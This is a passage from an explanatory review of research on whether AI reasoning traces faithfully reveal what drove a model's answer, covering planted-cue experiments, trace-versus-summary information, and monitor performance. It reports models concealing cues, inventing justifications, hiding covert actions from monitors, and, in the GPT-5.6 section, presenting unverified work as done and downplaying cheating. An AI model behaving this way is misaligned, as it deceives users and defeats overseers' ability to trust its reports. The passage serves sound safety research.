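METR makes a similar distinction with an invented trace. The clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and in the trace the model says it "saw" in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2 and then add 7 to get 23. The dream is a fabrication, so the trace fails a strict test of faithfulness. But the trace still contains every step from the clue to the answer, and a reader could easily suspect that the model had not solved the original problem, so METR counts such traces as faithful in a relaxed sense. This relaxed test works well when using the clue takes arithmetic that appears in the trace, but a bare verdict like the analyst's leaves much less for a reader to notice.

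The dispute matters in practice because many researchers treat traces as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought did so, including 16 of 42 on medical AI. In reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that common tests count incomplete traces as unfaithful. Models mentioned more of the planted hints when they were allowed to write more, and a hint could affect the answer through the trace even if the trace never mentioned it. For example, the note might lead the rail-yard tool to write "probably armour" early on, and that phrase might then determine the rating.

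If traces are often incomplete, what a trace includes is better evidence than what it omits. A trace that mentions the note gives the reviewer a good reason to run the tool again without it. A trace that doesn't mention the note is only weak evidence that the note had no effect. Korbak and colleagues likewise warn that a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety when the model can do the task without writing out its reasoning.

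Interpretability research, which studies a model's activations directly, may reveal what the trace leaves out. A model does a great deal of computation while reading the file, before it writes the first token of the trace, and more with every token after that. No training method could get all of it into words. This is a reason to develop tools that read internal states instead of relying on models to verbalise everything, though current tools may not be good enough. Pachocki mentions monitoring activations as one option for OpenAI. Researchers can also use the two approaches to check each other. Korbak and colleagues suggest testing whether the tokens that seem important to a monitor also stand out in the activations. A reviewer who uses a closed model can do none of this, because the company keeps both the activations and the trace to itself.

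### What a summary can lose or add

The case for preferring a trace to its summary seems almost mathematical. The data-processing inequality, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state and then criticise, holds that computing on data can't increase its mutual information with anything else. Suppose the tool runs many times on the same file, and let C be what the rating rested on in a given run, either the note or the image. With X for the input and Z for the trace as before, and S for the summary,

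I(C; S | X) ≤ I(C; Z | X)

This holds if the summarizer works only from the trace and the input, plus any randomness of its own. If it also reads the answer, the summary could reveal something the trace doesn't, but no more than the trace and answer reveal together. The comparison also assumes that the reader has the input. Otherwise the summary could mention a note in the file that the trace omitted, though this would tell the reader about the file and not about the run. The "fake" reasoning that the developer had a second model invent for empty summaries is an extreme case. It was written without the trace, so it can reveal nothing about the run beyond what the input and answer reveal.

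The inequality doesn't show that the justification is less informative than the trace, because the model produces its answer from both the trace and the input. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes experiments that rejected the simpler idea that the input affects the answer only through the trace. For example, a trace could end without a verdict, and the justification could then cite "an earlier assessment". The reasons to expect less from the justification come from training and experiments.

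The inequality doesn't determine even whether to display the trace or the summary, because it assumes an ideal reader. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, the rating depends on the note 50 times and on the image 50 times. The trace mentions the note in 40 of the first 50 runs and in none of the others, and it contains no other clue. An ideal reader guesses "note" whenever the trace mentions it and "image" otherwise, and is right 90 times. If the summary keeps the mention in only 16 of the 40 cases, the same reader is right 66 times using the summary. The trace provides 0.61 bits of information about the cause and the summary provides 0.18, while one bit would be enough to identify the cause every time.

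If a reviewer has two minutes to read the five-page trace and spots the mention in only 10 of the 40 cases, they will be right 60 times with the trace, compared with 66 times with the short summary if it is easy to read in full.

Xu and colleagues build this kind of limit into the definition of information. They restrict the reader to a set V of prediction methods and define usable information as

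I_V(Z → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | Z)

where H_V is the lowest average prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, that any method in V can achieve. Processing can increase this quantity. An encrypted message contains as much information as the plain text for someone with unlimited computing power, but decrypting it makes it far more useful to everyone else. A good summary may do the same for a long, rambling trace.

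Anwar and colleagues give two reasons why a real monitor falls short of an ideal one. It may fail to predict the model's answer from the trace, or it may predict the answer but fail to recognise the behaviour it is meant to detect. They expect the second failure to be the main one with current models. A human reviewer would fail in a similar way by reading the sentence about the note without seeing why an unexplained verdict matters. A shorter text won't help with that unless the summarizer is told what the reviewer needs to find out.

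A summary written for a specific question could therefore serve the rail-yard reviewer better than the trace, for example if the summarizer had to list everything in the file that changed the provisional rating. The summary in the original example mentioned only "earlier reporting", which is hard to act on. The full trace may not help people much more than a summary anyway. In an experiment reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), people who saw traces were only slightly better at judging whether answers were correct than those who saw summaries. An operator who stores the traces can still show reviewers a targeted summary first.

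## Experiments with planted cues

An operator can run the tool with and without the analyst's note to find out whether the note changed the rail-yard rating. Researchers make the same comparison with cues planted in hundreds or thousands of questions, and they usually have another language model check the traces. Many published figures on how much a trace reveals come from experiments like this.

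### How the method works

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, using language models that wrote out their reasoning when prompted to. They biased the prompt towards one answer, for example by attributing that answer to an expert. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the design as sets of similar cases that differed in the biasing feature. The feature affected the answers but did not appear in the written reasoning.

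Most later experiments follow the same steps. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, then ask it again with a cue that points to a different option. They calculate the reveal rate only from the cases where the answer switches to that option.

A model's answers vary from run to run, so some will switch to the cued option by chance. The cue did not cause those switches, so there is no reason for the trace to mention it, and counting them makes the reveal rate look too low. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic corrected for this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (April 2025). They estimated the number of chance switches from the number of answers that moved to an uncued option.

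Let p be the share of questions where the answer moves to the cued option, and q the share where it moves to some other new option. If each question has n options, there are n − 2 of these others. If lucky switches are spread evenly, each option gets q/(n − 2) of them, so the share of switches that the cue caused is

α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) × p)

If traces acknowledge the cue in a fraction a of all switches to the cued option, the corrected reveal rate is a/α, capped at 1.

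Suppose adding a cue to 1,000 four-option questions moves 200 answers to the cued option and 40 to one of the two remaining options. Then α = 1 − 0.04/(2 × 0.20) = 0.9, so the cue caused about 180 of the 200 switches. If 54 of the 200 traces acknowledge the cue, the raw reveal rate is 27% and the corrected rate is 30%.

METR objects that lucky switches are not spread evenly, because a model can often rule out one or two options and guess among the rest. It ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 hard science questions with no cue. The model got 52 wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. The uneven spread matters most when the cue points to the correct answer. If 60 of the 200 switches in the example would have happened anyway, the corrected rate would be 54/140, or 39%.

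Other designs make it less likely that the model reaches the cued answer by chance. METR used mathematics problems with whole-number answers and kept only those that the model had failed in all ten attempts. *CRoS* (2026) starts with open-ended questions that the model answers correctly, then plants a cue to a wrong answer that the model is unlikely to give without the cue.

### Anthropic's results

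Chen and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with six types of cue:

- the opinion of a user or a professor
- an earlier answer attributed to the model itself
- a visual mark beside one option
- metadata that contained the answer
- grading code that contained the answer
- a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer.

Averaged over the six cue types, the reveal rate was 25% for Claude and 39% for R1, as noted earlier. Cues that hinted at wrongdoing were not consistently revealed more often. For the class of cues that includes the unauthorised-access message, Anthropic reports rates of 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that left out the cue were on average substantially longer than those that acknowledged it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

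The reveal rate was lower on harder questions. Relative to its level on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, it was 44% lower for Claude and 32% lower for R1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This is not good evidence against the argument that hard tasks force a model to write down its reasoning, because the cue was just as easy to use when the question was harder. The traces for harder questions also had more other material in them. Lucky switches may also explain part of the drop, since a model changes its answer more often when it is unsure.

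Anthropic also tested whether more outcome-based reinforcement learning would raise reveal rates. It trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, expecting that a model that relied more on its trace would also reveal more in it. Reveal rates rose at first, by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, but then levelled off at 28% and 20% despite much more training.

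In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that matched the cue. The model learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the test settings its traces mentioned the cue less than 2% of the time. Many traces instead contained arguments for the wrong answer. Anthropic gives the example of a medical question about which of four things increases cancer risk, with a cue that points to fish. The trace contains a long argument for fish but no mention of the cue. Unlike the prompts in Yan and Hewitt's experiments, these prompts contained a cue that the traces could have mentioned.

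A commenter on the forum post for *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* thought it would be a mistake to give up on traces because of these results. The commenter made the necessity argument that a model can use cues this simple without written reasoning but would probably need it to plan to deceive its developers. Anthropic accepts that its tasks did not require a trace and that its scenarios were somewhat contrived. The argument is a fair defence of traces for catching elaborate plans, but not for catching simple influences like the rail-yard note.

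### Twelve open-weight models

The 2025 figures came from two models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families, including a version of R1. Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, once without a cue and once with each of six cues. For each question, all six cues pointed to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 of the 41,832 runs, the model switched to the cued answer under one of the five text cues. A Claude model acting as judge found an acknowledgement of the cue in 69.7% of those traces.

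| Cue | What the model reads | Reveal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Expert opinion | A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question contain an answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automated grading system expects this option | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

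The sixth cue moved the target answer to position A. It produced only 186 switches and added no wording that a trace could refer to.

The models' traces mostly mentioned cues that involved breaking rules and often left out cues that involved social pressure. Young had instead expected the traces to leave out subtle cues more often than obvious ones. The rail-yard note, which gives a colleague's verdict without reasons, is most like the professor's opinion, which the traces acknowledged in only about half of cases.

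The consistency figure may be too low, because Young did not correct for switches that happened by chance. If as many as 186 of the consistency cue's 650 switches happened by chance, equal to the total for the reordered options, the corrected rate would be about 50%. The same correction would raise the unauthorised-access figure by only about five points, because that cue produced 3,232 switches.

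Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this difference. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, acknowledged cues in 56.3% and 81.0% of cases. Rates could also vary by cue within a single model. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grader cue in 96.4% of cases and the professor cue in 24.2%, so an operator could not infer much from a good average about the cues in their own files. These rates apply only to the trace, and Young found far fewer acknowledgements in the answers.

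R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests three reasons: more explicit cues, possible updates to the model, and a different standard for what counts as an acknowledgement. Some evidence supports the third. In 2026, researchers reran Anthropic's test and used two models to judge the same R1 traces. They counted far fewer acknowledgements with Claude 3 Opus as the judge than with the newer Claude Opus 4.8, and the Claude 3 Opus result was close to the original 39%.

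### What counts as an acknowledgement

A companion paper, Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), examines how much the standard matters by applying three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces. A search for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of the traces. The figure rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models also voted on the traces that matched no pattern. The Claude judge, which decided whether the cue had served as a reason for the answer, gave the 69.7% reported in *Lie to Me*.

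The panel method and the Claude judge differed by up to 30.6 percentage points on individual models. The largest gap was for Qwen3.5-27B, which ranked first of the 12 models with 98.9% under one method and seventh with 68.3% under the other. The two methods disagreed most about the professor's opinion, where the panel method found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases and the Claude judge in 53.9%. Only the panel method found one in 883 of those cases, and only the Claude judge did in 2 cases.

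The disagreement is mainly about traces that mention a cue without stating that the answer relied on it. In a typical example, the trace mentions that the professor suggested B, then works through the chemistry and also reaches B. A pattern search counts this as an acknowledgement, but the Claude judge does not, because the trace presents the professor's view as incidental. Young considers both readings defensible and had no human labels to decide between them.

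Such a trace shows a reviewer that the professor's opinion was in the input, which is reason enough to run the question again without it. But the trace is also misleading. In all these cases the model gave a different answer without the cue, so unless the answer changed by chance, "I also arrive at B" is a false account of how the model reached B.

Automatic judges also make plain mistakes. For *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava compared their judge's labels with their own and found that the two agreed on 80% of traces. Most of the traces contained no acknowledgement, so a judge that always answered "no" would also have agreed with them often. When the judge reported an acknowledgement, it was right 36% of the time, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated part of their analysis using only traces that contained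 none of the cue's words, and their conclusions held.

### Traces that carry a cue without naming it

Zaman and Srivastava's main objection is that a trace omitting the cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. If so, the same model should mention the cue on some attempts and not on others.

To test this, they generated 128 traces per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the cue. If c of the n traces that reach the cued answer mention it, that chance is

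1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For instance, if 16 of 128 traces mention the cue, a single trace does so 12.5% of the time, but a set of 16 traces contains at least one mention about 90% of the time.

When the cue was a professor's opinion, Google's small Gemma model reached nearly 90% at 16 traces, while two Llama models stayed below 50%. When metadata or black squares marked an answer, extra attempts made almost no difference in these three models, though the rates rose somewhat for Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. Incomplete reporting is therefore a plausible explanation for some cues but not for others.

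An operator who can read raw traces could use this by running the tool 16 times and searching all the traces for the note, but a reviewer with one trace can check only the first run.

Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether a cue can influence the answer through a trace that never mentions it. They measured how the probability of the cued answer changed when they altered either the prompt or the trace. To measure the cue's direct effect, they added it to the prompt but kept the trace written without it. To measure its indirect effect, they left the cue out of the prompt but substituted a trace written with the cue present.

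Suppose the rail-yard tool gives "probable military transport" a probability of 5% on the file without the note. Adding the note but keeping the original trace raises this to 25%, a direct effect of 20 percentage points. Leaving the note out but using the trace written with it gives 60%, an indirect effect of 55 points. The note therefore affects the answer mainly by changing the trace.

With the professor's opinion as the cue, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though none of the traces acknowledged the cue. The traces therefore affected the answers and were not meaningless excuses written after the decision, but a reviewer still could not learn from them that a professor's opinion had influenced the answer.

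Training may also weaken this indirect route. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints and then changed the hint's value in either the prompt or the trace. As ordinary reinforcement learning continued, the answer depended more on the hint in the prompt and less on the hint in the trace. Additional training measures reversed this shift, so reinforcement learning does not inevitably cause it.

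### Whether newer models still follow the cues

The method works only if models follow the cues, and Anthropic has said that its newer models mostly don't. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report published with the model in May 2025, Anthropic said that the model used planted cues substantially less often than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all. By October 2025, the company said this had left it without a reliable measure of faithfulness. METR had similar trouble even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ignored many of METR's cues more than 85% of the time and kept trying to solve problems that were too hard for it.

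Tests in 2026 suggest that Anthropic overstated the change. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) planted simple cues for eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and all eleven followed them more often than chance would explain. The 2026 rerun of Anthropic's test covered 30 models, including ten Claude models, and every one still followed some wrong cues. Newer Claude models did so less often than the 2025 ones, but much more often than "hardly at all". They followed correct cues more readily, so the answer to this dispute depends partly on the kind of cue.

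In the rerun, all 30 models also acknowledged cues more often when the cues were wrong. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 after the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without help. Young describes a larger gap in an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave R1 logic puzzles with hints. R1 acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

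A likely explanation is that a wrong cue conflicts with the model's own working, so there is a disagreement to mention in the trace. Dhoot and colleagues saw this in OLMo-3, a model whose developer has released versions from several stages of training. After being trained on example responses, the model often derived the correct answer in its trace, noted that the planted key disagreed, and described switching to the key's answer. After the next stage, which used pairs of better and worse responses, it followed the cue less often, but when it did, it tended to construct an argument for the cued answer and present this as its own insight.

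Experiments that use only wrong cues, such as those in *Lie to Me*, may therefore overstate how often traces acknowledge correct cues. In the rail yard, the earlier analyst's note may well be right, so the acknowledgment rate there may be lower than in these experiments.

Companies withhold the raw traces of current closed models, so these experiments cannot have measured them. The 30-model rerun judged newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models on summaries. The text that Dhoot and colleagues judged for these companies' models must also have been a summary or reasoning written into the answer. If a summary never mentions a cue, the model may have left the cue out of its trace, or the summarizer may have dropped it. Among the 30 models, the newest GPT models were some of the most likely to follow wrong cues, and they rarely acknowledged them. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the summaries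 contributed to that low rate of acknowledgement.

### Cues that take working out

One way to follow up on the commenter's objection to Anthropic's experiment is to make the cue harder to use, as Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind did with Gemini models in 2025. One version of their cue stated the wrong answer in a tag beside the question, and another gave a calculation that led to that answer. According to Dhoot and colleagues, the models often followed the simple cue without mentioning it. They followed the complex cue little more often than chance, and when they did, they frequently wrote out the calculation.

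METR published a similar experiment in August 2025. It wrote 131 cues, ranging from brainteasers buried in emails to bare answers, and measured how well each model could work out a cue when it had to answer immediately. It collected 21,272 traces in which the cue was too complex to use without written reasoning. Only three plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the cue, and the researchers thought even those might be labelling errors.

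This is strong evidence, but it depends on METR's relaxed test of faithfulness. When METR required the trace to mention the cue, models failed fairly often even on complex cues. METR also had to use a prompt it calls "rather unnatural" to make the models follow the cues reliably, and that prompt may have made them mention the cues more often.

METR then gave another model each mathematics problem, the trace and the output, but not the cue, and asked whether the first model had used one. This detector caught 99.3% of the traces that relied on a cue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It also caught about 99% of cases with the easiest cues. The model could not solve these problems without a cue, so an answer without a proper solution was itself suspicious. The rail-yard reviewer can't rely on that sign, because someone who looked honestly at the photograph might also rate it "probable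 military transport".

Dhoot and colleagues repeated Emmons' comparison on their eleven models. They measured the share of questions on which a model silently followed the cue, minus the share on which it chose the same option with no cue. For simple cues, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open-weight models to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex cues, it was close to zero for most models. The largest exception was Qwen3.5-122B at 17 points, though they had tested that model with a different kind of complex cue. The experiment can't show whether the models were unable to decode the complex cues silently or were less inclined to follow a cue they had to reason about.

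Which cues count as complex also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 could do most of the multi-digit multiplication in the test without written reasoning, while most of the other models could not. An operator who switched to a more capable model might therefore lose some protection without noticing. However, models usually mentioned complex cues even when they could have decoded them without written reasoning. Silent following did not exceed 30% for any combination of model and cue type. Dhoot and colleagues warn that mentioning the cues seems to be a habit, which further training could remove.

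### Failures where the trace was necessary

The results so far fit the idea that a trace is informative when the model needs it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, October 2026) reports cases that don't fit. The researchers planted no cues on their main tasks, which avoids the complaint that cues are artificial. Instead, they removed one fact at a time from real or realistic records, such as the details of a thyroid patient.

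Their main model, Qwen3-8B, had to choose among ten thyroid conditions. The researchers kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace, so the trace could not be a justification for an answer the model already had. For each fact they generated at least 1,000 traces with it in the record and 1,000 without it. If the model gives the correct diagnosis with probability p₁ when the fact is present and p₀ when it is absent, then at least

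R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct diagnoses depended on the fact. For example, if removing the patient's sex lowers the success rate from 62% to 50%, then at least 12 of every 62 correct diagnoses, or 19%, depended on it. The traces should then treat sex as a factor at least 19% of the time.

In the actual results, R averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry called "query on thyroxine". The traces almost never presented either as an influence on the diagnosis. A language model judged whether each trace did so, and merely repeating the fact from the record did not count. For each failure, the researchers read ten traces that the judge had marked as not mentioning the influence, and agreed with it every time. On a second medical task, the traces also under-reported the influence of age and sex.

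Most of the influence of the patient's sex and the thyroxine entry must have passed through the trace, even though a reader would not have found it there. Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model instead used its trace for the difficult parts of the diagnosis and added the fact at the end, in a single step that needed no writing. They took traces written without the fact and found the point where the model had settled on an answer. They then inserted the fact into the record without changing the trace. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

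Bürger and colleagues conclude that asking whether a trace is necessary is too simple, because even a fact that acts through the trace may do so by slightly shifting many steps that are about something else. They expect traces to become reliable only when the model must spend many consecutive steps mainly on the fact itself, as it would with METR's brainteasers. They have not yet tested this.

The models in that study were small, with at most 31 billion parameters, and the mechanism behind the failures is still unknown. But in the rail yard example, the note could plausibly shift many steps slightly. After reading "Assess military", the tool might estimate the covered load at 10 metres instead of 8, describe its outline as low and angular, and give the depot more attention than the cement works. Each step would appear in the trace and could pass for an observation about the photograph, but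 a reviewer who read every line would find no mention of the note.

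## Comparisons of trace, summary and answer

When the rail-yard tool follows the analyst's note, its trace mentions the note but its final justification does not. Most of the planted-cue experiments counted acknowledgements only in the trace, so they can't show how common this mismatch is. Young reanalysed the responses from *Lie to Me*, searching each trace and answer separately for words connected with the cue. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports the results for 10,506 responses in which one of the 12 open-weight models gave the wrong answer that a cue pointed to.

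| | Answer mentions the cue | Answer omits the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the cue | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| Trace omits the cue | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

The trace mentions the cue in 87.8% of these responses, and the answer mentions it in 32.8%. At least one of the two mentions it in 88.2%, so reading the answer as well as the trace adds almost nothing for finding cues. An answer that omits the cue also gives little reassurance, because the trace mentioned the cue in 82% of the 7,056 responses with such answers.

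The table covers only responses that matched the cue. Young's analysis excluded roughly 25,000 others in which the model gave a different answer, though many of those traces presumably mention the cue too, if only to reject it. Without them, the table doesn't show how many harmless mentions a reader would have to check for each one that mattered.

The average of 55.4% also combines two different groups of models. For five models, the cue appeared only in the trace in 84.6% to 94.7% of cases. Step-3.5-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest rates. The five models together produced 39% of the responses but 63% of the trace-only cases. Among the other seven, the rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 58.9% for OLMo-3-7B-Think and was 33% overall.

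A model with informative traces may still write uninformative answers. In *Lie to Me*, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's traces acknowledged cues more often than any other model's, but in 92.5% of its responses that were influenced by a cue, the answer left out a cue that the trace mentioned. An operator who chose this model for its traces but showed reviewers only the answers would lose nearly all of the benefit.

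### What a keyword search can establish

Young's search used a short list of words for each cue and counted any text that contained one of them. Some of the words, such as "unauthorized" and "leaked", rarely appear by chance, but others are common in ordinary reasoning. A trace about electric circuits may well contain "source", one about genetics may contain "sequence", and almost any trace might describe a fact as "consistent" with an option. Chance matches are more likely in the traces, which typically ran to more than 4,000 tokens, than in the answers, some of which were a single letter. Young regards the method as conservative because it misses paraphrases, but chance matches raise the count.

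*Lie to Me* offers a check on this. A Claude model judged nearly the same set of traces and counted a cue only if the trace treated it as a reason for the answer.

| Cue | Words that counted as a mention | Cue in the trace only, by keyword | Trace acknowledges the cue, by Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | previously, prior answer, consistent | 72.2% | 35.5% |
| Unauthorised access | unauthorized, stolen, leaked, confidential | 62.7% | 79.4% |
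| Grader | grader, scoring, evaluation | 56.2% | 77.7% |
| Metadata | metadata, source, tagged | 55.4% | 69.9% |
| Expert opinion | professor, expert, authority | 38.7% | 53.9% |

For the consistency cue, at least half of the trace-only cases must contain a keyword but no acknowledgement, because the search put 72.2% of cases in that group while the judge found an acknowledgement in only 35.5% of all traces. The unauthorised-access result is much more reliable. Its keywords are distinctive and appear in about 83% of the traces, close to the 79.4% in which the judge found an acknowledgement.

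The judge's figures also give a rough lower limit on how often, across the whole experiment, a trace acknowledged the cue but the answer never named it. The judge found acknowledgements in 69.7% of the traces, while only 32.8% of the answers contained any keyword. Even if all of those answers came with traces that the judge accepted, that would leave about 37% of the responses with an acknowledgement only in the trace. This figure is approximate because the samples differ slightly, but it means that loose keywords don't fully explain the gap between traces and answers.

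Another weakness is that Young counted a response as influenced whenever it matched the cue's wrong answer, even if the model would have given that answer anyway. This probably makes little difference. For the five text cues, Young counted 10,320 such responses, and *Lie to Me*, which required the model to switch from its earlier answer, counted 10,276. However, neither paper corrects for switches that happened by chance, which make answers look less informative than they are.

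Young's figure of 88% for traces that mention the cue is much higher than the reveal rates of 25% and 39% that Chen and colleagues found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1. Much of the difference arises because keywords detect mentions of the cue, not acknowledgements of relying on it. When the Claude judge replaces keywords, Young's figure falls to about 70%. The rest of the gap probably reflects Young's different models, more explicit cues and more generous judge. Young's cues were also always wrong, which tends to raise the rate.

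The 88% therefore measures how often a reader could find some sign of the cue in the trace. It is much weaker evidence of how often the trace accurately describes the cue's role.

The professor's opinion, the cue most like the analyst's note, appeared in both the trace and the answer in 58.8% of cases. With OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, however, it appeared only in the trace in more than 97% of cases. The rail-yard reviewer's chance of seeing the note in the answer would therefore depend heavily on the model.

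### What the answers contained instead

Young also read more than 60 of the influenced responses to compare the traces with the answers. In models with high trace-only rates, the most common pattern was an answer with no reasons at all. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash's trace identified option A as correct but switched to C after noting that the supposed answer key gave C, and the answer was just the letter C. None of gpt-oss-120b's 819 influenced responses mentioned a cue in the answer, and the example Young prints is also a single letter.

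A bare letter is a natural reply to a multiple-choice question, and it gives no justification that could mislead. The 55.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a written justification leaves out what produced the answer. Young doesn't report the rate for answers that gave reasons, which is the figure the rail-yard reviewer would need.

Some answers did give reasons. One question, about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, shows two ways of handling the cue. The planted answer, supposedly obtained through unauthorised access to the answer key, was that these patients have fewer mineral deposits on their catheters. Step-3.5-Flash identified another option as medically correct in its trace, but its answer defended the planted option, "as indicated by the provided answer key", without mentioning the unauthorised access. A reader would at least learn that the model was relying on something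 it had been given.

R1's answer to the same question is closer to the rail-yard justification. Its trace also contained an argument for the other option, that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth. But R1 explained in its answer that diabetic patients often produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to form deposits, and this explanation appears nowhere in the trace. It sounds like medical reasoning, and a reader without the trace could not tell that the model produced it only after settling on the answer.

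R1 had one of the two lowest trace-only rates, so a low average rate doesn't rule out an invented justification in a particular case. A model may also mention a cue openly and still follow it. R1 often mentioned the professor in its answers but followed the professor's wrong suggestion on 328 of 498 questions.

Young found a few traces in which the model planned what to leave out of its answer. In one, gpt-oss-120b decided not to state that an option was false, giving the risk of confusion as its reason. This is evidence that some omissions are deliberate, at least in the sense that the decision appears in the trace. Most omissions can be explained more simply, since a model that has learned to write clean answers will drop the working. Young suggests that training on outcomes encourages this, but did not test it.

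A comparison without planted cues gave a similar result. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) sorted the steps in traces and in the reasoning written in answers, using a scheme teachers use to classify thinking tasks. Evaluation steps, such as checking and judging, made up 18.8% of the steps in the traces and 5.4% of those in the answers. Recalling facts and applying methods together made up nearly three quarters of the steps in the answers.

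These figures are shares of steps, so they don't show which doubts disappeared. But they suggest that the verdict missing from the rail-yard justification ("On the image alone, it's undetermined") is typical of what answers leave out. Such omissions may be harmless in a worked mathematics solution, since the reader can check each step. But a reviewer who has to judge how close a decision was loses the passages that would help most.

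### Asking the model to show its working

An operator who can't get the trace might ask the model to write out its reasoning in the answer before giving a rating. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tests whether such text can substitute for the trace. Across six reasoning models, the requested reasoning differed from the traces in recurring ways, including the amount of self-talk, checking and backtracking. The gap was wider on harder questions and when the reasoning changed the final answer.

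When models knew they were being monitored, they also hid covert actions more successfully in requested reasoning than in their traces, and monitors found it harder to detect from the requested reasoning that the models had followed a planted hint. The paper concludes that requested reasoning cannot directly replace the trace when studying covert behaviour.

One of the models was Claude Sonnet 4. Customers normally receive only a summary of its thinking, so the researchers may have compared the reasoning they requested from it with a summary.

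The rail-yard tool has no reason to hide anything from a monitor, so the concealment result matters less there than the finding that requested reasoning resembled the trace least when the answer had changed. The note did change the tool's rating. Asking the model for its working before it gives a rating may still be better than asking for a justification afterwards, because the model could use the working to reach the rating. But the reviewer would still be reading text written for an audience.

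### When the answer departs from a reassuring trace

A reviewer who has the trace sometimes needs the answer too, although Young's results might suggest otherwise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released that summer, describes such cases. OpenAI used another model as a monitor to look for particular behaviours. The monitor received the trace alone, the actions and final answers alone, or everything the model had generated. Monitors that could read the trace generally did substantially better than those limited to actions and answers.

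But the monitor that read only the trace did worse with GPT-5.6 than with its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on tasks with unreliable tools and coding tasks that had no solution. The monitor had to detect when the model was not open with the user about the problem. In the missed cases that OpenAI reviewed, the model recognised in its trace that the tools were unavailable, but it often treated the failure as temporary, considered speculative workarounds or planned to disclose it. The model could then present unverified work as completed in its answer, which the monitor did not see.

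Suppose the rail-yard tool tries to fetch a later photograph of the truck and the request fails. The trace contains "No later image. I should tell them that", but the tool's answer is that later imagery supports the rating. A reviewer would need to read both to notice the contradiction, because the trace alone looks like the start of an honest answer and the answer alone looks well supported.

OpenAI saw something similar when it tested whether GPT-5.6 would promise future work it had no means of carrying out. The traces often included a plan to avoid such promises, but the model still made subtle ones in its answers. Each measurement included only two to five such cases, too few to show how common the problem is.

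In a more serious case from OpenAI's internal use, GPT-5.6 edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although OpenAI's monitor reported that it knew it hadn't. When challenged, it found that its script had simply assigned the expected result. OpenAI published only the monitor's summary of this case, so outsiders have to trust that account of what the model knew. Forkast, a trade news site, likewise reported that GPT-5.6 often called its own strategies cheating in its trace but played them down or left them out when reporting to the user.

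Access to the trace doesn't always help, even when the trace contains relevant information. In one experiment, Li and colleagues planted hints from an authority and had a monitor use the traces to tell which answers had changed. The monitor did this correctly on a small set of cases, but a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well. To show that the trace helps, one therefore has to compare it with what a reader could learn from the answer alone. If the rail-yard reviewer already knows about the analyst's note, they can see without the trace that the rating agrees with it. They would need the trace, or a second run without the note, to learn whether the agreement was a coincidence.

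### Training the trace and answer to match

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, collect further cases from frontier systems in which the trace does not match the answer or action. They try to reduce this mismatch with training that rewards traces that make the model's own answer easier to predict than other traces for the same question do.

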